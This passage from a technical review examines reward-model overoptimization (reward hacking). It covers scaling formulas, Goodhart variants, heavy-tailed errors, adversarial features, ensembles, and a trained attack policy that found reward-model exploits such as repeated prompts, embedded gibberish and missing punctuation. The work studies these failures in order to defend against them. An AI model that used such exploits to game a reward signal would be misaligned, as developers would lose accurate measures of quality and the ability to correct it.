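Those tests need examples of the exploits. Many studies report only a curve showing how true quality changes as a policy trains harder against a reward model. The curve typically rises, peaks and falls. All three views predict that shape, but they might still differ on details such as why it turns down and how far it falls.

### Gao's two formulas

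Each point on such a curve would normally take many human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of annotators, as Wolf's team did later. Gao's team used 90,000 comparisons from a 6-billion-parameter gold model to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

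They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), and the best of 60,000 gives 10. The gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

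$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs how quickly further optimization reduces it. For best-of-n with made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$. Reaching that peak means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at $d = 5$, which would require choosing from about 200 billion answers.

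Gao's team settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

If exploits are attacks, a stronger policy might be a better attacker. Gao's team compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same. More recent results point the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models judging which of two stories was better.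 When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, one with 4 billion at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may just learn faster.

### What the gold score leaves out

There is no label gap with a gold model, so any fall in Gao's gold scores comes from the model gap. The experiment therefore shows that overoptimization can happen without annotator mistakes, but not how much worse those mistakes would make it. Gao's team call this the main limitation of their work.

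A gold model can also be wrong about the answers that optimization finds. One of the team's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model's top choice out of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. If a reward model and its gold model share a weakness, the curve will keep rising while the answers get worse.

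Raychev and colleagues found signs of this. In one of their settings, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line when the gold model rated the policy highest. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on ordinary pairs of stories, at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained on them peaked lower than policies trained on judges that answered without reasoning first, and they lost more after the peak (an average of 130 Elo points, against 60). The reasoning judges may be less reliable on unusual stories. But the gold model also answered without reasoning first, and its preferences may change when the stories become unusual, so Raychev's team don't claim to know the cause. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and split 42 to 38.

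### Why ordinary noise cannot cause the fall

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and Gao's team used them to interpret its curves.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the optimizer's curse under another name: selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a reward model's score is $S = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is an error. Measure both from their averages, and let them be normally distributed and independent of each other. Then answers with a score of $s$ have an average true value of

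$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

This is because the remainder $V - \lambda S$ has covariance $\mathrm{Var}(V) - \lambda(\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X))$ with $S$, which is zero. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score $s$, and $V$ averages $\lambda s$. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, $\lambda$ is 1/4, and an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, worth one point above average. Because $\lambda$ is always positive, a higher score always means a higher average value, so noise of this kind can't make quality fall.

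*Causal Goodhart* arises when the score and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause, as when informative answers tend to be both long and good. Gao's team expect this to slow the gain on the curve, much as noise does. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent that manipulates the measure, and they thought their policies were too weak to do that.

That leaves *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection leads to unusual cases where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. Gao's team attribute the fall, and so $\beta$, mainly to this effect. They concluded this by elimination and did not examine what the high-scoring answers had in common.

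They also worked out what repeated updates should do. Suppose developers cover a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and retrain the reward model after each. If every stage follows the same formula and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot R_{\text{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The updates add $\beta d \log k$, so they offset the extrapolation errors in $\beta$ but don't reduce the noise in $\alpha$. Taken literally, the formula implies that four stages would put the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and Gao's team say the formula must break down once the stages are short enough. When Wolf's team later tried repeated updates, the gains were already shrinking after three rounds.

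### Heavy tails

The argument by elimination has a gap, because it assumes that the reward model's errors don't have a *heavy tail*. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors have heavy tails, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score without writing better answers, while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point in KL divergence.

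Suppose one answer in $t^3$ scores above $t$, so one in a million scores above 100. A policy that produces such answers once in a hundred tries raises its average score by more than a point, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces answers scoring above 10,000 once in ten thousand tries also gains more than a point, but its divergence is only about 0.002 nats. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so a KL penalty does little to prevent the change. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, gaining a point this way would take about 5 nats with scores above 10 and 50 nats with scores above 100.

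Heavy-tailed noise can also turn the curve down. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, then among the top scores, higher ones go with lower true values. The very highest scores come almost entirely from error, so the answers that get them are about average. But if the error is independent of the true value, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a worse one. Extreme selection can then wipe out the gain, but however heavy the error's tail, it can't make answers worse on average than choosing at random. So if best-of-n leaves the true quality below its starting level, the reward model's errors must favour bad answers.

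Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to also score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the evidence was ambiguous for the larger model's scores on random tokens. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would need 13.35 nats of KL divergence to gain 0.026 points. They could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and more extreme exploits may exist.

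Kwa's team proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes true value rise without limit. But Gao's team measured a fall in true value. Kwa's team think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, though they also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the public ones.

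The paper gives an example of how little the errors need to depend on true value for overoptimization to occur. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The reward model is exactly right about every answer more than one point from the average in either direction, but its scores for the middling answers contain a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. If one keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and gradually raises it, their average true value still climbs to about 0.74 and then drops to about 0.32, because more and more of the high scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors. (The paper says that the average eventually returns to zero, but it in fact rises slowly back towards a limit of 1, the top of the middling range.) The fall happens only because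 the reward model is less reliable about some answers than about others, and involves neither unfamiliar answers nor a false idea of quality.

When errors depend on true value, the weight of the error's tail is a poor guide to how much harm overoptimization does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) gives a case in which true value declines faster when the tail is lighter.

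The training method can also change the shape of the curve without any change in how the reward model ranks answers. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs. This preserves the order of any two answers but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With a KL penalty, the gold score then rose and collapsed. When the team replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a few rare answers much more common, the gold score rose and levelled off. Best-of-n is unaffected by this kind of stretching because it uses only the order of the scores.

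Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack one by choosing raw tokens, its scores under a KL penalty had heavier tails, and scores from a separate reward model rose, then fell. So a reward model that looks well behaved on a random sample may behave differently under a directed search.

### A ceiling without a fall

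Gao's formulas describe how quality changes with optimization but give no clear rule for how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, each possible answer has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain over the starting policy is at most

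$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit holds because moving a KL distance of $K$ can raise the average of a normal quantity by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data can't help a policy do better than pick the best of those. The second limit rises very slowly, since the square root of $\log M$ grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The practical advice is to increase the KL budget in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

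The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score, up to n = 8,192. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. These results barely distinguish the first two curves, but the square root fit better for the larger reward models. The pattern was similar when the team flipped about a third of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so more comparisons always meant more prompts. The gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

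The theory explains why gains run out, but it doesn't explain why quality falls. To prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model whose score for each answer is the *conditional mean*, the average true value one should expect given all the comparisons:

$$\hat r(i) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid \text{data}]$$

Any answer a policy then picks based on the data has an expected true value equal to its expected score. Optimizing harder raises the score, so it also raises the expected true value, until the data allow no further gain. An answer that no comparison covers gets the average score, so optimization doesn't favor it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the same remedy ("just use Bayes!") when it calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat.

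A fall therefore means the reward model is not ideal in this sense. It ranks some answers above others that the evidence favours more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model without assuming an ideal reward. It shows that unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, a capable enough optimizer does worse than a policy chosen without any such information. A suitably limited optimizer can still do better than that policy.

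### Two faults, one curve

A reward model can overrate unusual answers because it learned a false rule or because it is right except for a few blind spots. Extremal Goodhart includes both. Manheim and Garrabrant call it *model insufficiency* when someone fits an overly simple rule to ordinary cases and then applies it to extreme ones. They call it a *change in regime* when the rule is correct wherever anyone has checked it, but the relation it describes is different elsewhere. Gao's example of extrapolation is a reward model that learns that longer answers are always better because longer answers won in its training comparisons. This is model insufficiency, and it is also the standard example of a reward model that learned the wrong preference.

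Even a complete description of the scores may not show whether a reward model has made an isolated error or learned the wrong concept. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common: one has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a true value of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4 but a score of 0.64. Best-of-n raises the average true value from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4, then lowers it to 0.47 at n = 100. The paper computes all three scores by the same rule, 60% true value and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the third answer scores highest because it has a lot of that feature. From the scores alone, however, the third answer looks like an isolated error.

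Two invented reward models show how closely the curves can match. The first scores answers only by length, and longer answers score higher. The true worth of an answer $L$ standard deviations longer than average is $0.6L - 0.1L^2$, which rises until $L = 3$ and then falls. Only about one ordinary answer in 740 is longer than that. The second reward model correctly scores every sensible answer, and the worth of these answers has a standard deviation of 0.6. But on some prompts it gives its highest score to a piece of nonsense worth 10 points less than an average answer. The nonsense is rarer on some prompts than on others, so best-of-n picks it on 1.6% of prompts at n = 10 and on another 3.2% of prompts with each tenfold increase in n.

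| n | True gain, model that learned length | True gain, model with blind spots | Prompts on which nonsense wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 11.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 14.4% |

No realistic experiment could distinguish these two curves, although the two reward models need quite different remedies.

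The averages hide a difference between the two models. At n = 100,000, nearly all of the first model's choices are somewhat too long, while the second model's are excellent on about 86% of prompts and worthless on the rest. A developer who plotted the gold score for each prompt separately would see this at once. But a false rule can also cause bad answers on only a minority of prompts. A preference for length may do no harm in essays but ruin answers that should be one word, and the plot would then look much like the one for blind spots. The developer would still have to read the bad answers and check whether a short rule predicts them.

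## Whether exploited features are real signals of preference

A short rule that predicts which bad answers a reward model overrates may describe something annotators respond to, or only a quirk of one network. Researchers who study image classifiers have debated the same question about the invisible changes to an image that make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often work by altering patterns that really do help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had previously attributed the mistakes to flaws in the networks.

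### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

Ilyas's team calls any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number a *feature*, such as a measure of how furry the image is. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

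$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

$\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, usually ones that people can't notice. A *non-robust* feature here is one that meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose ear shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and the attacker can lower this by at most 0.1. Ear shape is robust, because a correlation of at least 0.4 remains. If a faint texture has a correlation of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the correlation becomes −0.2, and the texture now points to the wrong class.

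Ordinary training does not favor ears over textures as features for a classifier, since both reduce its errors. Length plays a similar role in a reward model, except that people can see it.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To show that non-robust features are real patterns, Ilyas's team trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a new class, altered the pixels slightly until the classifier put the image in that class, and labelled the altered image with it. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The team then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

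They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. When the choice was random, visible features such as ears and tails gave almost no information about the label. Under the fixed rule, those features would mislead a classifier that learned from them into calling a normal dog a cat. They also ran both versions on part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, with the images grouped into nine classes.

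| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The new classifiers apparently learned to recognise normal dogs from invisible changes to pictures of other things, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of dogs. If different networks learn the same patterns, that would also explain why an attack on one often fools another. When the team trained five kinds of network on the altered images, the kinds that learned most from them were also those the original attacks fooled most often.

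Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to attribute all adversarial inputs to useful features. If all such inputs were due to bugs, better training methods might be enough to remove them. Because some exploit useful features, developers also have to make sure that networks learn the right features. The disagreement over whether the features exploited in reward models are real signals of preference is much the same.

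### Leaks, copies and bugs

The altered images may still have contained traces of visible features. Goh (2019) tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple linear model that could use only ten robust features. The model classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on the images with random labels, so some of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. After training on the images labelled by a fixed rule, it classified only 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from those images is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3%.

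In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) suggested that the new classifier was copying the old one, whose predictions had become the labels. He trained a network to about 63% accuracy and collected the 18,768 training images it still misclassified. A new network, trained only on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong answers as labels, classified 49.7% of normal images correctly. So a network can learn from another's mistakes without any attack. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying useless features would not help the new network with normal images. If the first network had learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it might label a horse on grass as a frog, and a network trained on this mistake would get better at recognising real frogs.

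Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced attacks that exploit no such pattern. He searched for changes that made one network misclassify an image while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, still classified it correctly. These attacks succeeded against their target 98.6% of the time but against a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these attacks, the new classifier correctly classified only 2.5% of normal images, compared with 23.7% with standard attacks. This also counts against Wallace's explanation, because here too the labels matched the first network's predictions, but the new network learned nothing useful from them.

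Nakkiran also showed that labeling mistakes can create such bugs. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and flipped 10% of the labels. A simple rule could classify these images correctly even after a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained on them was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained until it matched nearly all the labels, including the flipped ones, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Annotators disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, so a reward model trained to fit every choice could develop similar weak spots, even if the right concept was easy to learn.

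In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common bugs are among successful attacks. They showed each attack to four other networks trained like its target. They attributed the attack to a bug if those networks' predictions changed by less than a tenth of their usual difference between images of the two classes.

| Largest change allowed to a pixel (of 255 brightness steps) | Share of successful attacks that look like bugs |
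|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Attacks limited to tiny changes mostly exploited bugs, while attacks with more freedom almost always altered features that the networks shared. Crawford's team suggests that useful features shape a network's responses most during training, so an attack that follows those responses tends to find them. If reward models are similar, a policy that can change its answers a lot may exploit real correlates of preference more often than bugs. The comparison is loose, though, because a policy writes text and learns by trial and error.

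The two kinds of attack also differ in how well they withstand random changes. After random cropping, rotation and colour changes, 95.1% of standard attack images still fooled the network, but only 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method did. The network classified most of the remaining Nakkiran images correctly. This suggests a simple test for exploits of a reward model. If paraphrasing an exploit or reordering its sentences removes its high score, the cause is probably an isolated weakness in the model. If the score stays high, the model is more likely to be responding to a general feature, such as length or tone.

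Bugs and features may also need different remedies. Crawford's team tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights have little effect. For the smallest attacks, it reduced the share that looked like bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter shared features stayed the same.

### Predictive features that nobody wants

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, one that used labels and three that did not, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Finally, they measured how well each network's internal representation could be used to classify normal images, compared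 with that of a network trained in the same way on normal images.

With robust features from CIFAR-10, even the worst of the four methods kept 79.1% of normal performance. With non-robust features, the worst kept only 30.7%. On a harder set of images, the figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Li's team concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that help mainly with one kind of training. A sceptic could answer that a network trained to fill in gaps has little reason to learn faint differences between classes, so the patterns may be real but irrelevant to that task.

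Non-robust features may also be fragments of things people can see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained classifiers on altered images with random labels, as Ilyas's team had done, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have performed at chance. They correctly classified 21–23% of the CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%, and 24–31% of images from nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. When the labels were changed by a fixed rule instead, accuracy was lower, at 11–14% and 22–24%. Springer's team thinks many non-robust features respond to small parts of a visible pattern, such as a cat's whiskers.

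A reward model could learn partial signs of quality in the same way. Careful answers often mention exceptions, so a reward model may learn to give points for phrases that introduce one. A policy can then write such a phrase without having an exception to mention. Training the reward model to ignore these phrases would also remove some of its ability to recognise careful answers.

Cleaning the data may not remove exploitable features. Crawford's team trained a network in the ordinary way on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. When attacks changed images by up to 3 brightness steps, this network classified 42.2% of them correctly, against 3.7% for a network trained on normal images. With changes of up to 8 steps, the first network's accuracy fell to 2.0%. The successful attacks mostly used features that other networks shared, so the network had apparently built non-robust features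 out of robust ones. Similarly, Singhal's team found that the reward model for synthetic conversations still favoured length after they had balanced its data.

Buckner argues that the debate needs a category between signal and noise, the *artifact*, which can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing observed. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, which he saw as a jagged shape. The shape perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it came from his brain, not the forest. Whether something is an artifact can also depend on one's purpose. Lens flares are usually a defect, but the director J.J. Abrams put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film because he wanted the future to look bright.

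Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with several methods, since an artifact of one is less likely to appear in the others. He also suggests intervening on the feature to see what changes. For example, a migraine made him see a shape in the forest, so treating the migraine would have removed the shape but changed nothing in the forest.

Intervention is easier with a reward model, because a developer can add a feature to an answer without changing anything else and ask annotators to compare the two versions. If they don't prefer the new version, the feature was only correlated with quality in the training data. Otherwise, the feature is part of the preference that the labels record, though not necessarily the one the developer intended.

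### Crowded representations

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial inputs in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. If $h$ is the network's internal state, $v_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ the strength of that feature, then reading off feature $j$ gives

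$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because an ordinary input activates few features at once. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each then adds 0.01 to the reading of feature $j$, for a total increase of 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial inputs. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units, and found that networks storing more features were generally easier to attack. They couldn't control the number of stored features in an ordinary image classifier, but a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in its last layer as normal images did. They also offer an explanation for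 the results of Ilyas's team, which is that an attack activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, and a new network can learn from that mixture.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. The attacks found by a search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). As two networks' features became more similarly arranged, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. The team regards superposition as one sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability among several.

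*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this explanation with that of Ilyas's team. In a small network given 30 strong and 70 weak features, training on attacked inputs removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The weak features had a thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude, so dropping them did the network little harm. Dropping length as a feature might harm a reward model more.

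Proponents of the attack view can use superposition to explain why nonsense gets high scores. A reward model could represent helpfulness well and still overrate a string of nonsense that weakly activates hundreds of unrelated features. Superposition also makes shared errors harder to interpret, because networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their features similarly and could all overrate the same nonsense even if it has nothing to do with preference.

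### The same test for a reward model

A developer could run a version of the wrong-label experiment on reward models. She would pick one answer at random from each of many ordinary pairs and edit it slightly until an existing reward model scored it far above the other. She would then label the edited answers as preferred, train a new reward model on only these pairs, and test it on ordinary pairs that annotators had compared.

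If the fresh model predicted clearly more than half of the annotators' choices, the edits must have used something that is correlated with preference in ordinary answers. A result near 50% would suggest that the edits exploited a stray weakness or a pattern too rare in ordinary answers to matter, such as the word "galactic".

Goh's objection applies here too, because some edits might make the answers slightly better. In a stricter version, the developer would always edit the answer that annotators had rejected. A fresh model that judged by real quality would then pick the wrong answer in nearly every pair. If normal reward models predict 70% of annotators' choices, a model that learned only from quality in these pairs would predict about 30%. A result well above 50% would be strong evidence that the exploited features are real predictors, but a rise from 30% to 50% might only mean that the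 fresh model had learned to spot the edits and ignore everything else.

The fresh model should be built on a different language model from the one under attack, so that it doesn't inherit the same weaknesses. Even then, it would have learned a lot about good writing from ordinary text, whereas the image classifiers learned only from the altered images. It might therefore need very little information from the edits to recover a sensible idea of quality. A useful control would be a second set of edits, made by Nakkiran's method to fool one reward model but not others. If the fresh model did equally well with those, the result would provide little evidence about the exploited features.

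Even a clear positive result would not show that people want the feature. If every edit were padding and the fresh model learned only to prefer longer answers, it would still match the annotators' choices in 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, because annotators chose the longer answer that often. By this test, padding would therefore exploit a real signal of preference.

Two experiments described earlier give partial answers, because they discouraged a reward model from using an exploited feature and then measured its accuracy on ordinary pairs. Singhal's reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing when the WebGPT data was balanced for length (though the dataset also shrank), while Baldo's extra pairs against the counselling exploits hardly changed accuracy. Singhal's model had apparently relied heavily on length to predict preferences, while Baldo's could do without the features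 used by the counselling exploits. But Baldo's retrained reward model may have learned to reject only extreme cases, such as the habit of opening with "Okay", and kept a milder form of the same preference.

### Errors that reward models share

Developers can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores so that exploiting a mistake in one model is not enough. An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one answer in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate the same answer only once in ten billion answers. But all five will still overrate one answer in a hundred if they have learned the same wrong preference.

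Averaging has a similar limit. If each model's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ scores has an error variance of

$$c + \frac{1-c}{k}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold reward model to test three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble's members: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, the lowest score and the penalised average led to no overoptimization. The plain average led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to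 eliminate it.

In that experiment, most of the damage under best-of-n came from errors that the reward models did not share. We would expect this whether exploits were slips or concept errors, because each reward model could have learned a different wrong preference. One might have learned to reward length and another a confident tone. A padded answer would then get a high score from the first but not the second, and taking the lowest score would reject it.

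The experiment also makes ensembles look better than they would with human labels. Human annotators' biases would affect every member of the ensemble, but with a gold model there is no gap between the labels and the preferences they are meant to record.

Full ensembles take a lot of compute because each member is a complete network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried a version that needs less, in which three small output layers shared one network of 1.3 billion parameters. A policy trained against this version reached gold scores similar to one trained against three separate reward models, and both avoided the later drop seen with a single reward model. Any error in the shared network affects all three output layers. Their success may mean that the harmful errors arose mostly in the last layer, or that the three separate reward models also shared most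 of their deeper errors, perhaps because they started from the same language model.

Some biases, such as favoring long answers or agreement with the user, recur in separately trained reward models. If every member of an ensemble has the same bias, the policy will learn it, and a penalty for disagreement between members won't reduce it. Members would be more likely to disagree about a padded or flattering answer if they were trained on comparisons from different annotators, or if some of the datasets were balanced for length.

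## What optimizers find when they search a reward model for high scores

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can serve as a warning sign, but an attacker can also search for answers that cause it. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write answers that one leading reward model scored highly and another scored very low, since a high score is probably a mistake if another good model gives the same answer a very low one. The exploits they found were much stranger than those ordinary training usually produces. An exploit that turns up only in a dedicated search is weaker evidence of a wrong preference concept than one that turns up in ordinary training.

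### A policy trained to attack

The attacking policy earned this reward for each answer:

$$\text{attack reward} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the score from the target (the reward model under attack), and $r_2$ is the score from a checker (another reward model). $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that an answer scoring below $T$ always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The team set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the checker counted much more than a high score from the target. With $\lambda = 10$ and $T = 0$, an answer that the target scores at 1 and the checker at −3 gets a reward of 31, while a padded answer that both score at 3 gets −27.

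Bukharin's team attacked three reward models that did well on a public benchmark. For comparison, they trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and tried an older attack that swaps words for synonyms. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, compared about 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the annotators thought was worse.

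| Reward model (billions of parameters) | Policy trained to attack | Ordinary overtraining | Swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27) | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron (70) | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron (340) | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

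Ordinary overtraining did less damage than the attack. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy often wrote high-quality answers with only minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The reward model and the gold model disagreed about which answer was better in only about 8% of the overtrained policy's pairs, compared with at least 99% of the attack's. With the real reward models, annotators still judged about one in five overtrained answers to be worse than the alternative.

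The attacks barely transferred, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is limited evidence that the exploits were isolated slips, because the attack's objective produces much of the lack of transfer. When Skywork and Nemotron 340B were the targets, Llama-Nemotron was the checker, so training had already selected answers that Llama-Nemotron scored low. It is more informative that attacks on Llama-Nemotron failed to fool Nemotron 340B, because Nemotron 340B was not the checker for those attacks.

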